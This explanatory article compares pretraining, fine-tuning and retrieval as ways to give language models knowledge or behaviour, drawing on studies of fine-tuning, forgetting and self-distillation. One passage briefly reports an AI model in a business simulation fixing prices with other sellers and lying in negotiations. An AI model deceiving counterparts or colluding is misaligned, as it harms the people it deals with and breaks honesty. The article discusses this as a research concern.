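# Choosing between pretraining, fine-tuning and retrieval when the target is knowledge or behaviour

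## What are the options, and what is meant by knowledge and behaviour?

A language model is a program that takes text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. It writes by picking a token, adding it to the text and repeating the process. The probabilities depend on billions of numbers called weights, and training adjusts the weights to improve the predictions by some measure.

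Developers who want a model to know something new or act differently have three options. They can change the very large body of text on which the model first trains, fine-tune it afterwards on a much smaller set of examples, or leave the weights unchanged and give the model documents to use when it answers. These options differ enormously in cost and speed, and a method that works for knowledge, such as a price list, may do little for behaviour, such as honesty.

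### How developers build a model

Pretraining comes first. The model starts from random weights and learns to predict each token of a huge collection of web pages, papers, code and other text from the tokens before it. For a text of $T$ tokens, training minimises the loss

$$L_{\text{pre}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $x_t$ for the token at position $t$ and $x_{<t}$ for everything before it. The loss is low when the model gave a high probability to the token that actually came next, and every token in the text counts. (*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) gives the same formula with the sign reversed, as a likelihood to maximise.)

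Pretraining text isn't labelled as fact, style or example of behaviour, and the model learns whatever helps it predict the text. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), an essay from the AI company Anthropic, gives the example of a page that opens with "What is 347 × 28?" and the start of a worked solution. Continuing it correctly requires a grasp of long multiplication. Continuing a story about a man whose friend asks him for a reference for a job he also wants requires some model of his motives. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text but does not yet reliably answer requests.

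Many developers then add midtraining, which keeps the next-token loss but changes the text. The term has no standard definition. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) uses it for a phase between pretraining and post-training, longer than fine-tuning and shorter than pretraining, that mixes more specialised data with general text. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents a model family from the Allen Institute for AI whose data and intermediate versions are all public. Its base models trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen code, mathematics and general-knowledge questions, then on another 50 or 100 billion tokens that taught them to handle long documents. Midtraining stages vary greatly in size, and *K2-Horizon* (2026) used about 1.9 trillion tokens for midtraining alone.

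Midtraining also overlaps with later stages. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately included instructions and worked chains of reasoning in their midtraining text, so their base model had already been trained on a good deal of assistant-like behaviour before fine-tuning. Continued pretraining takes a finished model and gives it more next-token training on new documents, usually from one domain such as law or a company's own manuals. It is a separate option from midtraining, although *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) uses the two names interchangeably.

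Post-training begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The developer collects prompts with good responses and trains the model to produce the responses. For a prompt $P$ and a response $R$ made up of tokens $r_1, r_2, \dots$, the usual loss is

$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{j=1}^{|R|} \log p_\theta(r_j \mid P, r_{<j})$$

averaged over all the response tokens in the dataset. If a customer asks whether a desk comes in oak and a clerk replies, the model reads the customer's question but training rewards it only for predicting the reply. It learns to answer such questions and not to write them.

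The loss in ordinary supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the pretraining loss without the terms for prompt tokens. In *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2025) give prompt tokens a weight $\lambda_p$ and response tokens a weight $\lambda_r$, so that (0, 1) is ordinary SFT and (1, 1) is next-token training on the same conversations. They fine-tuned five models on three datasets, using 35 settings of the weights. Ordinary SFT never had the best average score in any of the fifteen pairings of model and dataset, and (1, 1) had it once. The best setting beat ordinary SFT by a relative average of about 6.55%, though part of that gain probably comes from choosing the best setting by its benchmark scores. Counting only response tokens is therefore a convention, and nothing in the loss itself makes pretraining a method for facts and SFT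 a method for behaviour. The two differ in what text they use, how much of it they use, and what the model has already learnt before training on it.

Two further methods often follow. Preference optimisation takes pairs of answers that a judge has ranked and shifts probability towards the better one in each pair. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes direct preference optimisation (DPO), which does this without a separate model to score answers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a reward model or an automatic check scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that this training usually includes a penalty for moving far from a reference model.

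The stages take unequal amounts of time. Ettinger and colleagues report that the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model took about 47 days for pretraining, midtraining and the long-document stage together, and about 9 days for all of post-training, on a cluster of up to 1,024 specialised processors.

### Giving the model documents when it answers

Retrieval involves no new training at all in its simplest form. Let $x$ be the question, $R(x)$ the passages that a search over some collection returns for it (a different $R$ from the response above), and $y$ the answer. Without retrieval the model draws its answer from $p_\theta(y \mid x)$; with retrieval it draws from

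$$p_\theta(y \mid x, R(x))$$

with the same $\theta$ in both. Ram, Levine and colleagues (2023), in *In-Context Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, built this in the plainest way available. They cut a collection into passages of 100 words, searched it with a standard word-matching method, and pasted the best passage in front of the text that the model was continuing. The model treats the passage as it would any other earlier text, and its predictions shift accordingly.

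The method that gave retrieval-augmented generation its name did involve training. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, split Wikipedia into 21 million passages and turned each one into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its content. A question became a vector as well, and the system fetched the passages whose vectors matched it best. It then weighted the answers by how well each passage $z$ had matched:

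$$p(y \mid x) \approx \sum_{z} p_\eta(z \mid x)\, p_\theta(y \mid x, z)$$

Here $\eta$ stands for the weights of the search component. Lewis and colleagues fine-tuned the parts that encode questions and write answers, and kept the passage vectors fixed. They called the weights the model's parametric memory and the collection its non-parametric memory, and showed that replacing the collection updates the system's knowledge.

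A model that uses retrieval can still draw on knowledge stored in its weights. On one set of real search questions, the system of Lewis and colleagues answered 11.8% correctly when none of the passages it had retrieved contained the answer. Text in the prompt can also shape behaviour instead of supplying facts. Marks and colleagues describe an early way to make a base model act as a rough assistant, which was to place fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant before the user's request and let the model continue the pattern.

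### Facts, format and dispositions

Suppose a furniture retailer puts an assistant on its website. The assistant must know this week's prices. It must answer in the house style: at most three sentences, no exclamation marks, and tax included in every price. It must also refuse to deceive customers, even when a lie would close the sale.

The prices are knowledge, meaning information about the world, or about the model itself, that the model can state and use. An assistant that can recite €240 for the oak desk, but cannot work out what six of them cost or whether the pine one is cheaper, has learnt little more than a sentence. Prices also go out of date. When they change on Monday, the assistant's answers about them should change, but nothing else about it should.

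House style is format, meaning the style, tone and layout of answers. An editor can judge it from a single reply without knowing whether the reply is true. For example, a reply written in three calm sentences can have good format even if the price it gives is a week out of date.

Honesty under commercial pressure is a disposition, a tendency to choose one kind of action over another across many situations, including ones the model never saw in training. A customer might ask whether a shelf will hold an aquarium when it won't, or whether a discount really ends tonight. The retailer cannot list all such cases in advance, and tests in which the model has nothing to gain by lying, such as ordinary questions about desks, reveal little about how it will handle them. Marks and colleagues describe a simulation in which Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, had to run a business for maximum profit.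 It fixed prices with other sellers and lied in negotiations to lower its costs.

Knowledge, format and behaviour can be hard to tell apart from a model's output. If the assistant quotes €199 for the €240 desk, it may have an old price, or it may have the right price in its prompt and quote a lower one to keep the customer interested. A better price feed fixes only the first fault. Similarly, a model can learn the format of a refusal (the apology, the offer of something else) without becoming more likely to refuse in an unfamiliar case. A model that can state the company's honesty policy word for word knows the policy but may not follow it.

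### The elicitation claim and the rule it suggests

Which method suits which target depends on what fine-tuning does to a model. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) gave an answer in *LIMA* that much later work supports or disputes. They fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model on just 1,000 prompts and responses, about 750,000 tokens, to test their Superficial Alignment Hypothesis: "A model's knowledge and capabilities are learnt almost entirely during pretraining". On this view, later training teaches the model which of its existing formats to use with people, so a rather small set of examples should be enough. By "alignment" they mean fitting a model to users' requests and preferences, not safety in particular.

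Fine-tuning elicits abilities and knowledge that the model already has. This idea now appears in textbooks. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes post-training as a stage that elicits task-specific behaviour, and *What Broke & Why* (2026) extends the idea to reinforcement learning, which can only strengthen attempts that the model already makes.

The hypothesis is loose as it stands. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, point out that it defines neither "knowledge" nor "capabilities" nor "formats", which has let supporters cite how little data tuning needs while critics cite tasks on which more data keeps helping. They propose a stricter version. Take a task $T$ and a target score $\delta$, and let

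$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta)$$

be the length of the shortest program that reaches the score when it has access to the pretrained weights $\theta$. The program may contain training examples, changes to the weights or a prompt; all of them count towards its length. The hypothesis then holds that for many tasks that would otherwise need a very long program, this number is small. That turns a yes-or-no dispute into a question of degree, although no one can compute the number exactly, and any program that works gives only an upper limit.

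A natural rule of thumb is to retrieve facts, fine-tune lightly for format, and use pretraining data for dispositions. If pretraining supplies nearly all of a model's knowledge and fine-tuning adds little, a few hundred examples are a poor way to teach it this week's prices, which did not exist when pretraining ended. Repeating a 47-day pretraining run every Monday is not feasible, so the prices should be retrieved and put in the prompt. If the model can already write in many formats and only needs to learn which one to use, fine-tuning on a modest set of replies in the house style should be enough. And if a model acquires a tendency to tell customers the truth mostly during pretraining, as it does knowledge, then developers should work on that tendency through the pretraining data.

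The first two parts of the rule need qualifying. Fine-tuning usually adds little knowledge, but that does not prove it cannot add any. The rule also omits continued pretraining, which could put a product manual into the weights, though not a weekly price list. The third part has weaker support, because Zhou and colleagues wrote about knowledge, capabilities and formats but not dispositions. It needs the separate premise that dispositions largely settle before fine-tuning begins.

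*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) argues against a rival to that premise, the view that a pretrained model is fairly neutral and gets its values from later training. The paper identifies this view as the usual assumption behind work on post-training. Its own term, the alignment prior, refers to the distribution over aligned and misaligned behaviours from which a base model draws when a prompt casts it in a particular role. It reports that the effects of pretraining data on this prior weaken during post-training but do not vanish.

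Marks and colleagues take a position between the two. They hold that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and that post-training "elicits and refines" one of them, the assistant. This extends the elicitation claim from format to character, but it does not clearly favour the third part of the rule. If an honest shop assistant is already among the characters, light tuning might be enough to select it, and pretraining data would matter mostly for characters that ordinary text lacks or portrays badly. The three researchers say they are unsure how complete this account is.

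The furniture retailer is unlikely to pretrain its own model, since Ettinger and colleagues estimate that the whole 32-billion-parameter run cost 2.75 million dollars, at two dollars per processor-hour. If dispositions settle early, the assistant's honesty will depend mainly on whose model the retailer buys. If they do not, the retailer can still influence it by training the model on its own examples of honest selling.

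## Is teaching a fact different in kind from teaching a behaviour?

The advice to retrieve facts and fine-tune for format assumes that a model learns the two in different ways. Zhao, Awasthi and Haghtalab (2025) dispute this in *From Style to Facts*, calling the split between customising a model for a task and adding knowledge to it "a distinction without a difference". To test the claim, they fine-tuned Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash on many kinds of information and looked for what made some of it hard to learn.

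### Ten tones and 259 articles

Their first experiment initially seems to support the usual advice. For the behaviour half, they collected 1,500 short exchanges between a user and a chatbot on everyday subjects such as food and films. A language model then rewrote the chatbot's lines in ten tones, including formal, sarcastic, melancholic and sycophantic. For each tone, they fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Pro three times, each time on a fresh sample of roughly 500 to 700 rewritten exchanges. They used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones.

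The ten tuned models then replied to prompts that were not in their training data, and another Gemini model tried to match ten replies to ten tones. It matched 96.3% of the replies correctly and got all ten right 94.7% of the time. The paper gives the accuracy of random guessing as 30%, which looks like an error, because random one-to-one matching would get 10% right on average.

For the knowledge half, the researchers took 259 Wikipedia articles about weather and sport in 2024. These events were new to Gemini 1.5, whose training data ended in November 2023. They trained three copies of the model on the full text, with 40 passes through the data, as for the tones. From each article they picked a few facts that nobody could have known before 2024 and wrote an exam question about each fact. One question was about the heat index at Iba in the Philippines on 28 April 2024, which was 53°C. The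 tuned models answered 11% of the questions correctly.

The two halves differ in more than their targets. Several hundred exchanges all demonstrate one tone, whereas the articles contain hundreds of separate facts. The tone models were also tested on the same kind of exchange they trained on, while the fact models trained on articles and then had to answer questions. Marking was more lenient for tone, because a judge who sees all ten replies only has to tell sarcasm from melancholy and can work by elimination, whereas an answer of 50°C for the heat index is simply wrong.

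### Varying the differences separately

Zhao and colleagues therefore built a grid of experiments that varied these differences separately.

| What varied | Values |
|---|---|
| Number of facts | 20, 200 or about 4,000 |
| Type of information | Numerical, categorical or emotional |
| Subject | A real entity, a fictional entity, or a persona for the model to adopt |
| Training format | Question-and-answer pairs, longer conversations containing such pairs, role-play questions and answers, worked reasoning that uses the fact, or Wikipedia-style articles |
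| Test | A direct question, a conversational question, a role-play question, a blank to fill in an article, an article sentence to complete, or a reasoning problem |

The grid produced nearly 700 fine-tuned models, each evaluated on all six tests. The paper's figure of about 4,000 experiments counts each model-test pair as one experiment.

The researchers invented the facts so that they could not have appeared in the pretraining data. They wrote the facts in contradictory pairs (a fictional referee issued 317 yellow cards, or 305) and picked one from each pair at random. Every fact got about 10,000 characters of training text, whatever the format. They kept only test questions that a model could answer reliably with the relevant information in its prompt, so a wrong answer was unlikely to come from an impossible question. This filter also removed the questions on which information in the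 prompt failed, so the grid cannot fairly compare fine-tuning with retrieval.

The most direct test of a difference in kind compared facts about personas with facts about outside entities, real or fictional. The models learned facts about the personas no more easily. One persona was Leif, a park ranger at Yosemite who knows over 750 miles of trails, specialises in high-elevation routes and talks about the park enthusiastically. The comparison is relevant to behaviour because a tone is something a model learns about itself, or about the character it plays, and this might have been easier than learning about the outside world.

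Persona training always used role-play, so that result may not hold for the other formats. The tests also checked only whether a model could supply the right information about a persona, and a model that can report Leif's enthusiasm may not sound enthusiastic. The experiment is good evidence that facts about the self have no special advantage in fine-tuning, but it shows little about how models acquire dispositions.

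**Number of facts.** Accuracy fell roughly as a power law as the number of facts rose from 20 to 4,000, meaning that each tenfold increase cut accuracy by about the same proportion. It fell even though the amount of training text and the number of passes also increased. The exact shape of the curve is uncertain because the grid had only three sizes, with one run at each of the larger two. The number of entities also rose, from one to ten to about 200, so some errors may come from confusing one entity with another.

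Numerical facts were consistently harder than categorical ones, especially after training on articles. Emotional facts, such as a baker's satisfaction when her dough rises, were usually at least as easy as categorical ones. The models' numbers were nearly always about the right size but wrong. For example, one model said a fictional legal campaign had 912 donors when it had 578. Zhao and colleagues say they have no convincing explanation for why numbers were harder.

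**Training format.** Models generally did best when the test resembled their training, but training on question-and-answer pairs worked well on nearly every test. It even beat training on Wikipedia-style articles when the test was to fill in blanks in such articles, whereas training on articles did little to help models answer direct questions. Every format carried about the same amount of information, so information density cannot explain the difference. The researchers suspect that a model has trouble recalling a fact directly if it learnt it in the middle of a long text. *Data Doping or True Intelligence?* found a similar pattern with other tasks. Models retained 48% of new facts after training on tasks such as question answering and filling in blanks, but only 17% of the same facts after translation and 20% after converting text into a structured data format.

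**Reasoning.** Fine-tuned facts were least useful in problems that required recalling them as an intermediate step. For example, to work out how many miles Leif would cover if he hiked half the trails he knows, the model must recall 750 and then halve it. Accuracy on such problems was fairly low in every format, even for models that could answer the direct question. Training on worked reasoning helped most, but models trained this way did worse on direct questions. A shop's AI assistant fine-tuned on prices might therefore give the correct price of one desk but fail to work out the cost of six.

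The opening experiment on 2024 events thus combined many facts, a lot of numerical detail and one of the weakest training formats. Each would have lowered the score whether or not teaching a fact differs in kind from teaching a behaviour, but the grid does not show by how much.

The results also come from old models and small datasets. Gemini 1.5 dates from 2024, and Zhao and colleagues chose to study fine-tuning on 10,000 to 100,000 tokens, which they consider the most common range in practice. Their 4,000-fact runs were far larger, at about 40 million characters, or very roughly ten million tokens. They expect different trends when fine-tuning grows into continued pretraining, so the weak results for articles may not hold for document training at a much larger scale.

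### From British English to the World Cup

Zhao and colleagues also argue from a series of increasingly specific instructions. An instruction to write in British English is plainly about style, and amounts to writing as if one were British. A more specific instruction is to act like a World Cup athlete who plays for England. An even more specific one is to act as if England had won the 2025 World Cup, and a model that does this has, on their account, learnt that England won. Each step adds some content, and it is hard to say at which step a behaviour becomes knowledge.

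The argument that teaching a fact is no different in kind from teaching a behaviour has some force, because developers can only judge a language model by what it does. A model that has learned a fact tends to write certain things and not others, and so does a model that has learned a style. Fine-tuning can use the same loss to make "colour" more likely relative to "color", or "England" relative to "Brazil".

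But small steps can still connect two very different things, and the last step is open to doubt. An actor can play England's captain after the final without believing that England won. A model might name England when a prompt tells it to act as a player, yet name another country when someone asks for a list of past winners. It would then have learnt a role, and the fact only in a weak sense, because information has to be available wherever it is relevant to count as knowledge.

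Zhang and Wu (2024), in *Dissecting Learning and Forgetting in Language Model Finetuning*, measured how style and facts enter a model during the same training. They trained three models on up to a million abstracts of biomedical papers. They call this fine-tuning, but it was closer to continued pretraining. Beforehand, they had ChatGPT rewrite 1,000 abstracts so that only one feature changed. One version kept the medical facts but put them in casual language, for instance, and another kept the academic style but made the facts false. With $N$ pairs of texts that share their content and differ in style, the model's preference for style A over style B is approximately

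$$\log \frac{p(\text{style}_A \mid \text{topic})}{p(\text{style}_B \mid \text{topic})} \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(x_i^A) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(x_i^B)$$

where $x_i^A$ and $x_i^B$ are the two versions of text $i$. The same subtraction with true and false versions shows how strongly the model prefers the facts.

The models quickly came to favour biomedical topics and academic style, which accounted for most of their improvement in predicting the abstracts. Learning facts accounted for a small part, which grew slowly. When Zhang and Wu used LoRA, which trains only a tiny fraction of the weights, the models learnt topic and style about as well as with full training, but learnt facts much less well on large datasets. Zhao and colleagues used LoRA in every run, so full fine-tuning might have reduced their losses at 4,000 facts.

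Zhang and Wu's results are consistent with either view. The different learning speeds could mean that style and facts are two kinds of target. They could also mean that style and facts lie at different points on one scale, since Zhang and Wu describe style as a simple feature and facts as complex ones, and style was present in every abstract while each fact appeared rarely. Zhang and Wu add that the line between content and style is not always clear, because technical terms belong to both.

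Some evidence suggests that facts and behaviours are separable inside the network. Tang, Wang and Zhang (2026) found in *Knowledge is Not Enough* that fine-tuning on new documents and reinforcement learning on how to use them changed the weights in nearly unrelated directions. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) taught models a question-answering task but almost no new facts by training only the attention layers. However, both studies compared a reusable skill with a collection of separate facts, so they do not show that teaching a fact differs from teaching a behaviour when the amount of information is equal.

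### How much information each target contains

Information theory gives a rough way to compare targets. Choosing one option out of $n$ equally likely ones takes $\log_2 n$ bits, where one bit is the answer to a single yes-or-no question. Suppose the furniture retailer wants one of ten tones and sells 4,000 products, each with a whole-euro price from €1 to €1,000. The calculation is an illustration and comes from no source:

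$$\text{one tone: } \log_2 10 \approx 3.3 \text{ bits}$$

$$\text{4,000 prices: } 4{,}000 \times \log_2 1{,}000 \approx 39{,}900 \text{ bits}$$

The price list contains about 12,000 times as much information as the choice of tone. Using Zhao and colleagues' estimate of about 5 bits for a tone barely changes the comparison. Most of the difference comes from the number of prices, since a single price needs only about 10 bits, roughly three times as many as the tone.

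The amount a model must learn also depends on how precise its answer has to be. If the model that answered 912 instead of 578 already knew that the answer had three digits, it still had 900 candidates, or 9.8 bits to learn. If any answer within 10% of 578 counted as correct, 115 of those candidates would do, and the model would need only about 3 bits. Learning an approximate number can therefore require about as little information as learning a tone.

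These figures depend on what the model has already learnt. Specifying a tone takes 3.3 bits only if the model can already write in all ten, and teaching it a dialect absent from its pretraining text would take far more. Vergara-Browne and colleagues build the same dependence into their measure of program length. *Bits That Count* proposes a related quantity, excess description length, to measure how much predictive information a model absorbs during fine-tuning. It is meant to distinguish a model that learnt something new from one that learnt to express knowledge it already contained.

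Very little information can be enough to bring out a broad ability. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, used reinforcement learning to train 13 numbers on top of a Qwen2.5 model with about 8 billion parameters. The tuned model scored 91% on GSM8K, a set of school-level mathematics problems. The 13 numbers take up 26 bytes, or 208 bits, which would hold about twenty of the retailer's prices. That is too little to encode how to do arithmetic, so the model must have had nearly all of the ability already. Supervised fine-tuning needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to reach the same performance, so the size of the update also depends on the training method. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* also reports that reinforcement learning needs very little trainable capacity, as expected from its information-theoretic reasoning.

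The weights have enough room for 4,000 facts, so capacity does not explain why they are difficult to teach. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) estimates that a model can store about 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter, and *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 4 bits after including later work. At 2 bits per parameter, 20,000 parameters could hold the whole price list, and a 7-billion-parameter model has 350,000 times as many. Getting the facts into the weights is slow, however. *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models* (2024) found that the number of facts a model had memorised rose with repeated training and levelled off only after about 1,000 passes.

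### Amount, precision and breadth of use

The labels "knowledge" and "behaviour" are therefore a poor guide to the right method. A developer would do better to ask how much the model has to learn, how exact it has to be, and in how many kinds of situation it must use what it learns.

For instance, the retailer might have twenty lasting facts, such as which countries it delivers to and whether it collects old furniture. These are knowledge, but they are few and most are categories, so fine-tuning on varied questions and answers is a reasonable option if customers will mostly ask about them directly. The price list is large and must be exact, which would count against putting it in the weights even if the prices didn't change every week. A house style rule of three sentences per reply is small, but a list of 600 approved product names, each with its own spelling and capital letters, is more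 like the price list, although an editor would call it style. The retailer should put that list in the prompt or look up the relevant names when needed.

Even a small amount of information can be hard to teach if the model has to use it in many ways. Leif's 750 miles of trails is a single number, and models could often state it without being able to reason with it. If a model has to use a fact in many calculations and comparisons, a developer should test those uses before relying on fine-tuning, because a good score on direct questions is little evidence that the model can handle them.

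Honesty under commercial pressure demands the most breadth. It may take few bits to specify if the pretrained model can already play an honest shop assistant, but it has to hold in situations that look nothing like the training examples. Zhao and colleagues found that accuracy depended heavily on how closely the test resembled the training. They tested recall, not conduct, but the same may well apply here. If the retailer fine-tunes on 500 honest replies about discounts, the assistant could tell the truth about discounts yet still assure a customer that a flimsy shelf will hold an aquarium.

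## What goes wrong when fine-tuning is used to teach new facts?

Suppose the furniture retailer fine-tunes its assistant on the price list anyway, and the assistant learns every price. It may then make mistakes it didn't make before, such as naming the wrong country for a supplier's town. It may also be able to recite the new prices but not use them. Researchers have measured both failures and found partial remedies for each.

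### Old facts fade as new ones go in

Developers had long suspected that training a model to state facts it has not already learnt teaches it to make things up. To test this, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, asked a model each question many times, with different sample questions in the prompt, and sorted the facts by how reliably it answered. A fact is HighlyKnown if the model's top answer is always right, MaybeKnown if it is right only under some prompts, WeaklyKnown if the right answer appears only among less likely ones, and Unknown if it never appears. Models learnt the Unknown facts slowly, and errors on old facts rose roughly in proportion to the number of Unknown facts learnt. Stopping the training early or filtering out the Unknown facts limited the damage.

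Kaplan and colleagues repeated the experiment in a way that separates learning a task from learning facts. They used simple questions, such as which country a place is in or what language a book is in. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 8,000 highly known facts and 8,000 unknown ones, and held back other highly known facts of the same kinds for testing. The known facts can teach the model only the format, a short, direct answer. Accuracy on the unknown facts therefore measures new knowledge, and accuracy on the held-out facts measures how well the model retains old knowledge. Kaplan and colleagues use "hallucination" narrowly, to mean a wrong answer to a question the model answered correctly before fine-tuning.

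The model learnt the format within one or two epochs (passes through the data), and its accuracy on the held-out facts peaked at 93%. That accuracy then fell by about 15 points as the model learnt the unknown facts, and levelled off only once it had learnt them. When the researchers left the unknown facts out of the training data, held-out accuracy stayed at about 96%, so fine-tuning harmed these facts only when it introduced new ones. Two larger models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, lost 11 or 12 points in the same way.

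These losses are for the facts that the models knew best. Accuracy on MaybeKnown facts fell further, from about 64% to 43% in the small model. Accuracy on WeaklyKnown facts was only about 15% to begin with, and training on the mixture barely changed it. Training on highly known facts alone also did harm, cutting accuracy on WeaklyKnown facts to 4 or 5%. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that practice on easily recalled facts may make the harder ones less accessible.

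### Which weights take in the new facts

Each layer of a language model has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which then transforms each token's representation separately. Earlier research had linked the feed-forward parts to storing facts, so Kaplan and colleagues trained each part with the other frozen. The scores are the share of questions the small model answered correctly.

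| Weights updated | New facts | Known facts in the training data | Held-out known facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention only | 0.010 | 0.946 | 0.931 |
| Feed-forward only | 0.941 | 0.997 | 0.782 |
| All | 0.946 | 0.990 | 0.780 |
| All, with no unknown facts in the training data | – | 0.999 | 0.958 |

Training only the attention weights taught the model the format but only 1% of the new facts, and did little harm to the old ones. Training only the feed-forward weights gave nearly the same result as training the whole model.

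The damage seems to depend on how many new facts the model learns, regardless of which weights are updated. Freezing weights protects old facts because it stops the model from learning new ones. Kaplan and colleagues also tried updating only some of the feed-forward matrices. With one choice of matrices, the model learned 24% of the new facts and its held-out accuracy was 0.883, while with another it learned 9% and its accuracy was 0.918.

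Attention-only training may also be less dependable in larger models. Kaplan and colleagues write that in the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models, training all of the attention weights was not enough to prevent forgetting, and updates had to be limited to a single attention matrix. Their detailed figures come from the small model and do not support this claim. Developers should measure the method's effect on the model they plan to train.

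### Learning new facts while protecting old ones

Freezing is no help to a developer who actually wants the model to learn the new facts. For this case, Kaplan and colleagues use self-distillation, which penalises a model for drifting away from an earlier copy of itself. They train for one epoch on known facts only, so that the model picks up the format, and save a frozen copy with weights $\theta_1$, the teacher. The model then trains on known and unknown facts together, as the student, with the loss

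$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}(\theta) + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{distill}}(\theta; \theta_1)$$

The task term is the ordinary next-token loss, and it pushes the student to learn the new facts. The other term compares the two models' predictions:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{distill}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\frac{\tau^2}{|M(y)|}\sum_{j \in M(y)} \mathrm{KL}\!\left(\mathrm{softmax}(z_{\theta_1,j}/\tau)\,\big\|\,\mathrm{softmax}(z_{\theta,j}/\tau)\right)\right]$$

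At each token position $j$, a model gives every possible next token a score $z$, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when the teacher's and the student's probabilities agree, and becomes large when the student gives little probability to a token that has high probability under the teacher. $M(y)$ is the set of positions that hold real text instead of padding, and dividing by its size gives an average over them. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the examples in the training batch.

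The temperature $\tau$ controls how much the less likely tokens count. Kaplan and colleagues set it to 0.5, which sharpens both distributions and gives more weight to the most likely tokens. The factor $\tau^2$ rescales the term to compensate for the temperature. They set $\lambda$, the weight of the whole penalty, to 1. Larger values of $\lambda$ protected old facts better but made new ones slower to learn.

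The method doesn't need the pretraining data, because the comparison uses the same examples as the task loss. With it, the student ended at 0.908 accuracy on the held-out facts, about two points below the peak, and still learnt 93.4% of the new facts. Methods that limit how the weights change did much worse, and the best of them, LoRA, ended at 0.834 on the held-out facts.

Kaplan and colleagues then used invented place names as the new facts to test which part of the predictions needs protecting. Applying the penalty only to the teacher's 76 most likely tokens at each position worked about as well as applying it to the whole vocabulary, while applying it to 76 random tokens gave no protection. The student apparently has to preserve the relative probabilities of the plausible answers, such as the countries where a town might be.

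### Why old facts suffer

The damage has three main explanations. A model that trains on answers it has no basis for might learn a general habit of guessing. It might run out of capacity, so that new facts overwrite old ones. Or each new fact might interfere with old facts whose internal representations are similar.

Kaplan and colleagues tested these explanations with invented places, each assigned to a real country. Some places had names built from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". A general habit of guessing should do equal harm with both kinds of name, and a shortage of room should do more harm as the number of facts grows, whatever the places are called.

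A million new facts about name-like places cut accuracy on real places by 39 points, but a million about random identifiers cut it by only about 4. The model learnt all the new facts in both conditions, so lack of capacity cannot explain the difference. The researchers also made in-between names by replacing one or two pieces of a name-like string with random ones. With 10,000 facts, the loss was 10.3 points for fully name-like places, 7.2 and 3.8 for the in-between names, and 2.1 for random identifiers. The loss was larger when the original model's representation of that kind of name was closer to its representations of real cities. Replacing the real countries with made-up labels hardly changed the results.

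A simple model of memory predicts this pattern. Let each subject $x$ have an internal representation $k_x$, its key, and each possible answer $y$ an output vector $u_y$. One training step on a new fact, with subject $x_j$ and answer $a_j$, changes the score of answer $y$ for an old subject $x_h$ by

$$\delta_y = \eta\,\langle u_y,\; u_{a_j} - \bar{u}_j \rangle \cdot \langle k_{x_j}, k_{x_h} \rangle$$

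where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\bar{u}_j$ is the average output vector under the model's current prediction. The first product gives the strength of the push towards the new answer. The second measures the overlap between the two keys, and it controls how much of the push reaches the old fact. If the model learns that Bergadena is in Greece, "Greece" also becomes a little more likely for Milan. The model forgets Milan's country when some other answer overtakes "Italy", so facts on which the right answer has only a narrow lead should be the first to go. That fits the heavier losses among MaybeKnown facts. The derivation assumes, among other things, that no two new facts share an answer, which was false in the experiments. Kaplan and colleagues use it to predict which facts will suffer more, and not by how much.

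The experiment does not fully rule out the guessing explanation, because a model might learn to guess only on questions that look a certain way. For example, it might guess about random identifiers and still answer normally about towns. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (Dang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives some reason to take this possibility seriously.

Researchers invented 3,000 people, each with a year of birth, a year of death, a degree subject and a university. They used continued pretraining to teach a Qwen2.5 model about 2,000 of these people, leaving the other 1,000 unknown to the model. They then fine-tuned it on questions about all four attributes of known people. In a second version of the fine-tuning, the birth-year questions were about unknown people instead. Accuracy on the birth years of known people who appeared in neither fine-tuning set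 was 55% with the first version and 25% with the second. Accuracy on the other three attributes fell by at most about three points.

This fine-tuning lasted only three epochs, whereas Dang and colleagues used 20 when they wanted a model to learn most of the new facts. Much of the damage therefore probably came before the model had learnt the unknown birth years, which is hard to explain by interference from stored facts alone. The difference in training mixtures may help reconcile the two studies. Kaplan and colleagues mixed equal numbers of known and unknown facts, so the model had plenty of practice at recalling real answers. In the second version of the birth-year experiment, the model could not recall the answer to any of the birth-year questions.

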